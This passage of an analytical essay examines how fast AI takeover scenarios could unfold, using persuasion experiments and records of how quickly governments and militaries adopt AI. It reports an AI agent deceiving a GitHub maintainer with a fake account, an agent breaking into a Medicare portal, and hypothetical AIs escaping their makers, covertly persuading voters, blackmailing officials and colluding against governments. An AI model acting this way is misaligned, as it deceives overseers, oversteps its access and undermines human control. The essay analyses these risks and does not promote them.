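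Another reason, taken almost directly from the 2019 essay, is that training rewards AI for high scores, and the systems are learning to game the grading. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) describes a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and created a false user to make its request look reasonable. This was small-scale social manipulation of one gatekeeper by an AI that was only trying to complete its task.

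Christiano's remaining reasons concern institutions. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice trouble and respond well. The companies' security is also weak, so if they slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. He wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed this. He thinks the fix would take months, possibly six to twelve, which is as long as the period in which he already sees a serious risk of takeover.

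He expects an AI to make governments even slower. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that it could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government took drastic steps to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether they were watching a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power. The AI could succeed by keeping the public uncertain for long enough, without persuading them of anything definite.

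In the takeover he describes to Patel, as summarized in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself out. Billions of superhuman copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government, plausibly within six to twelve months. This is close to the Sable story, and it leaves no time for institutions to drift over decades or for ministries to hand over their work piece by piece.

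Christiano has changed his timeline more than his argument. His essay already said that a sufficiently fast takeoff would look more like the familiar story of a sudden AI takeover, and he now thinks a takeoff that fast may be near. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

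The gradual scenarios would become more relevant if AI companies took Christiano's advice to stop training bigger and smarter models for now. He isn't asking anyone to stop using existing models, so a long pause would give ministries and armies time to adopt them while engineers worked on making AI safer.

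## How fast AI changes minds in experiments

Most scenarios in which officials or voters hand power to an AI assume that it is persuasive, and researchers have tested that assumption on tens of thousands of people. In a short text conversation, AI can be more persuasive than expert humans, but most of the effect fades within months. AI did far worse in a test where it had to persuade people covertly during everyday use.

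### Three strengths of persuasion

Scenarios differ widely in how persuasive they assume AI will be. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is at the low end, since it supposedly needs to be only as persuasive as a good lobbyist. Kastner's social media campaign relies on an AI closer to a top human politician, but with far more knowledge of each listener than any politician could have. Scenarios at the high end assume superpersuasion.

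Each level would produce different results in an experiment. An AI with a lobbyist's skill should do about as well as people who persuade for a living. An AI as good as the best politicians should match champions, and do even better when it has personal information about its listener. A superpersuader should win over nearly every opponent, and they should still agree with it months later.

### AI against debate champions

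*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between AI and human experts. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

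| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
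| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI shifted people by about 13 points on average. The best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments shifted them by 9.9 points. Of the participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The human persuaders increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

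The AI seems to have led because it wrote more than the debaters, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In scenarios about governments, a minister who wants a half-page memo or a two-minute answer takes away most of this advantage. But an AI that ties with coached champions would still argue better than most lobbyists.

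None of this comes close to superpersuasion. About half of the opponents weren't persuaded, and the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

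### Candidates are harder to sell than policies

People usually have firmer views about presidential candidates than about policy proposals. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study of whether AI can change views of candidates, which a team led by Hause Lin published in Nature in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

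The chatbots had a larger effect on people who opposed their candidate. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris about two months before the election, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by a little over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The shifts were around ten points in Canada and Poland, and also reached double digits in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

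The American result is probably the best guide to a high-profile election, because most voters had already heard about both candidates for months or years. Even that result may overstate how much AI would persuade people in ordinary life. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that nobody was arguing for the other side at the same time.

### What makes a model persuasive, and what it costs

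*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study so far. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions to see which mattered most for persuasion.

Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. More sophisticated psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. In both the 2025 and 2026 experiments, the more checkable claims an AI made, the more it persuaded.

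Training also mattered more than size. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen replies would change a person's mind most. Picking replies this way added 2.3 points to freely available models but only 0.6 to the leading commercial ones. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This makes persuasive AI harder to contain, but it also makes a lasting monopoly like the one in Tegmark's story less likely.

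Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These results count against Kastner's view that highly personalised nudges would make an AI's campaign much more powerful. However, the models in these experiments had only a short profile of each person, and an AI that had read someone's private messages for years might do better.

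Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first, and that about 30% of its claims would be wrong. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

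In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly any more likely to suspect an AI persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. But people who chat with an AI for fifteen minutes don't have to act on what it tells them. A finance minister who repeats a false figure in parliament will soon be corrected, so an AI adviser that was wrong 30% of the time would not keep the minister's trust for months.

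### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens without that guarantee. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

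One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers then counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month.

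| Treatment | Shift in support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One open conversation | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The researchers chose basic income partly because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. But after five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

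Low exposure explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who heard the covert arguments shifted their views about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. A passing remark may be too weak to change anyone's mind.

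People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but would also lose more customers. Outsiders could catch it by regularly asking the chatbot the same political questions and comparing its answers.

### How far could a chatbot move a national vote?

These results allow a rough estimate for a company that secretly uses a popular chatbot to help one candidate for a year:

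shift in vote share = voters who use the chatbot × users reached × effect on those reached × effect left on election day

The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Half of all voters regularly use this one chatbot, which is generous for a single company.
- The chatbot reaches 40% of them. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Someone who has ten conversations a week would have two or three about elections in a year, but politically interested people would account for most of them.
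- The chatbot changes the vote of 4% of the people it reaches. Wilkins, in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds*, reports roughly this figure, one person in 25, from the Nature study. It comes from open persuasion, so it is probably too high for a covert campaign.
- On average, 30% of the effect is left on election day. In the experiments, roughly 40% remained after one month and 15% after ten, and the campaign's conversations take place throughout the year.
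- Repeated conversations don't add up, people vote as they say they will, nobody exposes the campaign, and no rival chatbot argues for the other side.

The first row of the table gives the result, and the other two rows change some of the assumptions.

| Campaign | Voters who use the chatbot | Users reached | Effect on those reached | Left on election day | Shift in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
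| Covert, for a candidate, over a year | 50% | 40% | 4 points | 30% | 0.24 points |
| Bolder, for a candidate, a month before the vote | 50% | 80% | 4 points | 40% | 0.64 points |
| Open, in a referendum on an unfamiliar policy | 50% | 80% | 21 points | 40% | 3.4 points |

A different calculation, based on the eight-week experiment, produces a similar estimate. If covert persuasion moves users by 1 point and half of voters are users, the national shift is 0.5 points, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 1.9.

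A shift of 0.24 points changes the gap between two candidates by about 0.5 points, because each voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. In the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden won Georgia by about 0.2 points, Arizona by 0.3 and Wisconsin by 0.6. A covert campaign for Trump on this scale would have flipped Georgia and Arizona, but Biden would still have won the election. The bolder campaign would have changed the gap by about 1.3 points, enough to flip all three states and Pennsylvania, which Biden won by about 1.2 points, and Trump would have won the election.

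So a campaign like this could decide a very close election but couldn't produce the landslides in Tegmark's story. Running it longer would help only a little, because the effect of old conversations wears off and there was no sign in the covert experiment that the effect grew from week to week. The referendum is more worrying, but a company could hardly hide an open campaign that reached 40% of the electorate.

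### From strangers to ministers

In the takeover scenarios, the people who matter most are a few dozen officials who come to rely on an AI over months. The experiments tested members of the public, mostly in a single conversation on a question where being wrong had no consequences for them. Officials may be harder to persuade because they have staff who can check claims and rivals with a reason to expose mistakes. But they may also talk to the AI every day, so the effect of one conversation would have little time to fade before the next.

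The experiments offer some indirect evidence about such people. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and the researchers caution that AI might not beat someone the listener already knows and trusts. A minister's longtime chief of staff already has that trust, which an AI would have to earn.

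Velez and colleagues measured trust in their chatbot over the first four weeks, before it tried to persuade anyone. Average trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, a small increase for a month of regular use, though the chatbot was only planning trips and checking facts. Agent-5 has roughly three to six months to become a trusted adviser to most senior officials, so it would have to gain trust much faster, presumably by being far more useful.

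The evidence about officials is mostly anecdotal. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on AI influence in government, mentions a senior US Army general who said he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". It also says many political staffers use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. These examples show that people in government use AI and perhaps trust it to some extent, but not that it has changed a decision.

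### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Sceptics doubt that greater intelligence would make an AI much more persuasive. A Bocconi University article on a study of short written messages reports that larger models were little more persuasive once they could write a clear, relevant argument of about 200 words. Results for conversations also suggest slow progress. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, adding ten points would take about two million times as much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that human psychology sets a hard limit on persuasion.

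People's limited attention may constrain AI persuasion before a shortage of arguments does. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argues that political views are hard to change, that people distrust political messages, and that any new message competes with countless others. He recalls the fear that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had swung elections in 2016 with personally targeted advertising, a claim that later research largely debunked.

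Persuasion is also harder to practise than programming. An AI can attempt millions of programming problems and find out at once whether each answer works, but it needs a real person to find out whether an argument worked. In the 2025 study, a reply-picking model trained on 56,283 conversations added 0.6 points to the persuasive effect of the best commercial models. Learning to win a cabinet minister's confidence over six months would take much longer, because each attempt would last that long and there are few ministers to practise on.

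People who expect superpersuasion argue that a few religious and political leaders have won the devotion of whole nations, and that no law of nature makes those leaders the upper limit of persuasion. Sceptics reply that such leaders succeeded mostly because they suited the circumstances of their time, and that hardly any of them did it twice. We can't settle this from history because we don't know how many equally gifted people tried and failed.

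A better reply is that an AI adviser wouldn't need to be a great talker. The essay on AI influence in government argues that trusting the AI will usually be in the official's own interest. It describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. Over a month, a think tank report, emails from voters and a remark by his chief of staff all seem to confirm this, though most of it traces back to the same AI. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, so this time he listens.

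A critic replies in *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?* that this is a temptation to defer to a very competent adviser, and that "persuasion" is the wrong word for it. The critic is right, and the distinction matters for timing. An AI could win an argument in 14 minutes, but it can't show that its advice on an infrastructure bill was good until any problems with the bill have had time to appear. This deference would build up over months or years, though it could come sooner if officials already trusted earlier models and carried that trust over to new ones, as they do in *AI 2027*.

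Favours and threats could work faster than a track record. One writer in *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concludes that the most effective way to persuade people is to bribe or blackmail them, since they don't have to agree with you to do what you want. Agent-5 uses a mild version of this when it arranges deals between senators and officials. A senator can accept such a deal the same afternoon, whatever she thinks of the AI's arguments. But the AI must already know what both sides want and have something to offer them.

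## How fast governments notice, decide and adopt

Even an AI that a minister trusts can move no faster than the minister's government. That speed varied widely in 2025 and 2026. The Pentagon gave its staff a chatbot platform in less than two months, Australia's prime minister learned of an AI break-in after three months, and the US Army finished changing its fitness test after twelve years.

### Noticing: one alarming model and one late email

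In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, administration officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee in spring 2026 to weaken or drop AI safety bills. By early May they were discussing a government review of powerful models before release. President Biden had ordered something similar, and Trump had revoked that order on his first day back in office.

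Officials changed their minds because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting software flaws that they saw it as a national security risk. It changed the policy within a month or so, after more than a year of general warnings had achieved little.

The White House in *AI 2027* takes six months to grasp where AI is heading. The real administration reacted faster, but only to the danger of hacking. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump still answered with a slogan about winning. Hacking is unusually easy to demonstrate. The National Security Agency could use Mythos to search Microsoft's products for vulnerabilities, but it has no comparable way to check an AI for hidden goals.

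On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Period in 2026 | What was happening | Days |
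|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | Up to 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew, but the government didn't | At least 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | The news travelled from an agency inbox to the prime minister's office | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed a public address for reporting security flaws at 2:42 one morning, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They began to check it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on the fifth day. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about how long OpenAI took to disclose the breach. The complaint was fair, because 83 of the 92 days passed before the company told anyone in government, and a faster government response could have saved at most the remaining nine.

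In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers warned in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise on advanced AI and that voluntary information sharing would probably not be enough. They wanted the US government to prepare a plan for making sharing mandatory.

Three months is a long time in a fast scenario such as the Sable story, where the pandemic begins five to six months after the overnight test. A government that heard about the escape after 92 days would have two or three months left. It would also be unlikely to hear at all, because Sable's makers never realise that it has escaped, whereas OpenAI reported its own agent.

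### Deciding: orders in weeks, laws in years

Once officials are worried, a president can act quickly. Press reports of officials' discussions appeared in early May, and Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Officials settled the details in August, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House still hadn't published them in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

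The decision was modest, though. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to provide early access. The order also concerns models that a company is about to release, while the most dangerous AIs in the scenarios often do their damage inside the company, so OpenBrain could have complied fully without showing anyone Agent-4.

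Congress is much slower, even when almost everyone agrees. The Take It Down Act bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Only two members of the House voted against it, yet it took eleven months from its introduction in June 2024 to Trump's signature in May 2025. Platforms then had another year to set up a way of removing the images. The European Union's AI Act took 39 months from the proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, with most of its rules set to apply later.

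When Congress refuses a policy, a president may try to impose it by executive order. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an order that threatened states with lawsuits and loss of funding over such laws.

AI changes a great deal while legislators work. Egan and colleagues note that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take people about five minutes, and that GPT-5, two and a half years later, could complete tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. That is a 27-fold increase in 30 months. If progress had been steady, then:

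growth in task length during a delay = 27^(months of delay / 30)

AI could complete tasks that are about 25% longer after the two months that officials spent on the details of the June order, more than three times as long after the eleven months that the Take It Down Act took, and about 70 times as long after the 39 months that the AI Act took, if the trend held. ChatGPT came out while European legislators were still debating the AI Act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models that the Commission's draft lacked.

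After an election, a new president can revoke a predecessor's order within hours of taking office, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. Veto points, which are people or bodies whose refusal is enough to stop a change, can block one for years. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes how congressional committees have blocked the Air Force's attempts to retire the Global Hawk drone for over a decade. A crisis can speed up even a legislature, as when the Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

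In most scenarios, political steps bypass the legislature. *AI 2027* uses an amended contract, and Kastner's story uses an executive order. About a month seems realistic for such a step if it requires little of the companies. Egan and colleagues recommend writing contingency plans for particular AI dangers, which might shorten the wait for more demanding steps.

### Making it lawful: clearances and the Defense Production Act

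*AI 2027* gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to get a security clearance. In 2024, new top-secret clearances took about eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth. But a 2004 law set a target of 60 days for most clearances, and the Defense Department met it in 2010, before a huge backlog built up later in the decade. If one company's staff were given priority, they could plausibly be cleared in two months, especially with interim clearances, which let people start work before their investigations are finished.

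The mergers are harder to defend. Congress passed the Defense Production Act within eleven weeks of the start of the Korean War. Today it mostly lets a president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, direct scarce supplies and subsidise production. It can work quickly. On 27 March 2020, Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, and hospitals received the first ones about three weeks later, though the company had begun preparing its factory before the order.

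In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on their most powerful AI models, starting within 90 days. The Commerce Department didn't propose a permanent reporting rule until September 2024, and it still hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order four months later.

Neither president used the act to take a company's property. The original act allowed the government to requisition some property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, relying on his general powers as president. The steel companies sued, a judge ruled against him within three weeks, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure 55 days after it began. A president who wanted to force five AI companies to sell their computing power would have to stretch the act's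 power to direct supplies, and the companies would have a good case against that.

A real AI company has already resisted government demands. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which wouldn't let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration then tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and by May it was defending that designation in court. That dispute was about the terms of one contract, whereas in Veld's and Kastner's stories and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, companies give up far more and resist far less.

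### Putting it into practice: chatbots in weeks, weapons in years

Chatbots reached American officials very fast. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay by Joshua Marcuse of Google, describes the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The platform opened 54 days after the order to build it and had 1.7 million active users, over 42% of the defence workforce, in roughly six months. Google supplies models to the platform, so Marcuse has reason to be enthusiastic, but the figures are still striking. In May 2026, Google released a new model to the Pentagon and to consumers on the same day.

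Civilian agencies moved at a similar speed. The Food and Drug Administration announced in May 2025 that all its staff would get an AI assistant, and launched it less than four weeks later. In September the Department of Health and Human Services gave ChatGPT to all its employees, about a month after OpenAI had offered it to federal agencies for a dollar.

Officials didn't necessarily rely on the chatbots heavily. In half a year, the Pentagon's users had processed about 11 million documents, or between six and seven each. They had also built 100,000 custom agents, one for every 17 users. Some may have used the chatbots constantly, but the typical user had barely begun to use them.

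Weapons and routines take far longer. The table uses dates from Steckler's Carnegie paper, except for the chatbot platform.

| Change | From | Until | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence system | Contract, 1992 | First fielded, 2008 | 16 years |
| US Army fitness test | Start of development, 2013 | New test in place, 2025 | 12 years |
| Fire Scout unmanned helicopter | Contract, 2012 | Cleared for operations, 2019 | 7 years |
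| F-16 fighters for Ukraine | US agreement, May 2023 | First arrivals, August 2024 | 15 months |
| LUCAS attack drone | Contract, summer 2025 | First combat use | Under 1 year |
| Wartime approval of a Ukrainian drone | Start of testing | Approval | As little as 2 weeks |
| Pentagon chatbot platform | Launch order | Opening | 54 days |

Money and orders from the top don't reliably speed up adoption. In 2023 the Biden administration promised thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, but by August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds. Steckler attributes such failures to eight kinds of barrier, including culture, testing, weak industry and the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing units. Some of these barriers also slow down software. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update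 because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) likewise calls the American military's AI gap institutional, not technological. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, credits the Pentagon with spending 18 months removing obstacles that could be removed without new laws, but expects adoption to stay within a handful of offices unless the Pentagon also builds up staff and infrastructure.

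The newest test is the Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned headquarters for all the military's drones and robots. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. Two months later, the project's leaders set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for initial operations, according to a memo that Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but the leaders wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no law.

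One year is a believable target for setting up the headquarters. US Cyber Command began initial operations eleven months after the June 2009 order creating it, although it didn't become a full combatant command until 2018. But a headquarters is mostly people and offices, and the drones it is supposed to command will arrive at the same pace as in the earlier programmes.

### The four delays side by side

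| Delay | In the scenarios | On the record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 6 months from first briefing to understanding (*AI 2027*) | About a month for Mythos's hacking skill, 92 days for the Medicare breach |
| Deciding by order | Up to 3 weeks for a shutdown order (Veld), under a month for a committee (*AI 2027*) | About 4 weeks for a voluntary review, plus 2 months for the details |
| Deciding by statute | Mostly avoided | 11 months for the Take It Down Act, 39 months for the EU's AI Act |
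| Making lawful: clearances | 2 months (*AI 2027*) | About 8 months in 2024, under 2 months in 2010 |
| Making lawful: merging AI companies | About 3 months from contingency plan to merger (*AI 2027*) | No precedent; the steel seizure lasted 55 days |
| Putting into practice: advice | 3 to 6 months to become a trusted adviser (*AI 2027*) | 54 days to launch and 1.7 million users in about half a year, mostly light use |
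| Putting into practice: weapons | About 3 weeks (Veld), about 7 months (*AI 2027*) | 2 weeks for a cheap drone in wartime, otherwise about 1 to 16 years |

Veld's three-week timeline for putting an AI in charge of drone targeting seems a little less absurd given that Ukraine has approved drones in two weeks. But those approvals were for cheap drones with human pilots, in an army that can discard any that fail.

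### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption to limit the speed of the whole transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the other two. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption. Elsewhere, organisations still have to rearrange their work around the technology, which took decades with electricity. They cite a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The Pentagon's six or seven documents per user fit this pattern of wide but light use.

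Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that rivalry will make everyone reckless. The race between the United States and China has so far been mostly about building models, with no matching rush to put them in charge. Careless adopters tend to suffer the consequences themselves. After one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended the company's permit within weeks, while its more careful rival Waymo kept operating. On this view, an AI's abilities give it power only if people choose to hand power over, and they can do so slowly.

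In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied, among other arguments, that people don't wait for their institutions: doctors, lawyers and programmers took up chatbots on their own. *AI 2027* contains a reply that matters more for politics: a takeover doesn't require the average ministry to adopt AI. In its scenario, OpenBrain adopts its own AI first, and then a few dozen officials start asking it for advice. If those officials can delegate quickly, a takeover could happen while agencies such as the tax office still use software from 2010.

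How quickly an AI adviser's influence takes effect depends on what leaders are deciding. When the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* votes to keep running Agent-4, or the President turns down China's offer of a pause, nobody else has to adopt anything, so swaying a few people is enough to have the full effect immediately. A decision to fill the country with robot factories needs engineers, suppliers and local permits, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI adoption is slow is stronger there. Most of the early steps in the scenario are decisions to carry on, while most of the later ones require building something.

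*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement the two groups published in November 2025. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do, and that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They disagree about whether that is likely. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, so AIs shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems. Even the group that puts more trust in slow institutions as a safeguard agrees that governments need the capacity to follow what the companies are doing and to spot a secret burst of AI self-improvement.

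### Would armies hand over control?

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, also applies his findings to takeover in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026). He considers three ways an AI could defeat the armed forces: seizing their weapons, building its own, or getting leaders to order their troops to stand down. He finds all three unlikely, largely because the military won't hand over enough control.

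The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment is offline, under guard and useless without a crew. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for helicopters, drones and vehicles worth about $400 million. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. An army would have to replace most of its equipment before it became vulnerable, and armies do that very slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. He grants that an AI might get past any single obstacle but thinks it is unlikely to get past them all.

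An earlier paper, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), supports him, arguing that commercial AI succeeds because it works in favourable institutional conditions, which war may not provide.

Cotra reaches the opposite conclusion by considering the need for defence. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, once AI can find flaws in important software, developers need AI to find and fix them first, and auditors may need it to catch fraud that another AI has devised. Defending against intelligent drones that can hunt down anyone would require AI surveillance and drone police. Each step is reasonable, and refusing it would leave people exposed. Eventually every military would depend wholly on AI for protection from other militaries' AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even without sharing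 a goal.

Cotra's argument is most convincing for software. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws within weeks, and no factory had to change anything first. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Rodriguez in an interview that cyberwarfare will probably see the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI. Steckler's case is strongest for tanks and helicopters. Both could be right, since Cotra says only "eventually". Armies could depend on AI for cyberdefence in a year or two and for fighting on the ground much later.

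War would bring the dates closer together. Steckler's Carnegie paper concludes that a total war with a major power would lower most of the eight barriers. In *AI 2027*, fear of China has the same effect without a war. Judging by peacetime evidence, that fear would probably give governments new headquarters and software much sooner than a new army.

Steckler's facts about equipment are least reassuring in the case of the stand-down order. An AI that had persuaded, blackmailed or frightened a president would not need new weapons, but it would need officers to obey the president's orders. Those officers might well refuse to surrender their country, but they would be less likely to refuse an order that sounded routine, such as one to cancel an exercise or leave a data centre unguarded.

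### Quick advice, slow authority

Governments adopt AI advice quickly because an official needs only a login and can ignore the answer. They are slower to give AI authority because someone has to give that authority up, and often a rule has to change first. Pentagon policy, for example, requires autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a leader is extremely unlikely either to let an AI decide on a nuclear strike or to ask it for advice about one. The first claim seems right, but the second is much harder to believe of a government in which 1.7 million defence staff already have a chatbot at work.

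But formal authority can stay where it is while the real decision moves. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, once helped staff process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, and with Anthropic's Claude added it reached 5,000, according to an official whom Steckler cites in the Carnegie paper. Suppose that ten officers share 5,000 targets over an eight-hour shift:

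time per target = 10 × 8 × 3,600 seconds / 5,000 ≈ 58 seconds

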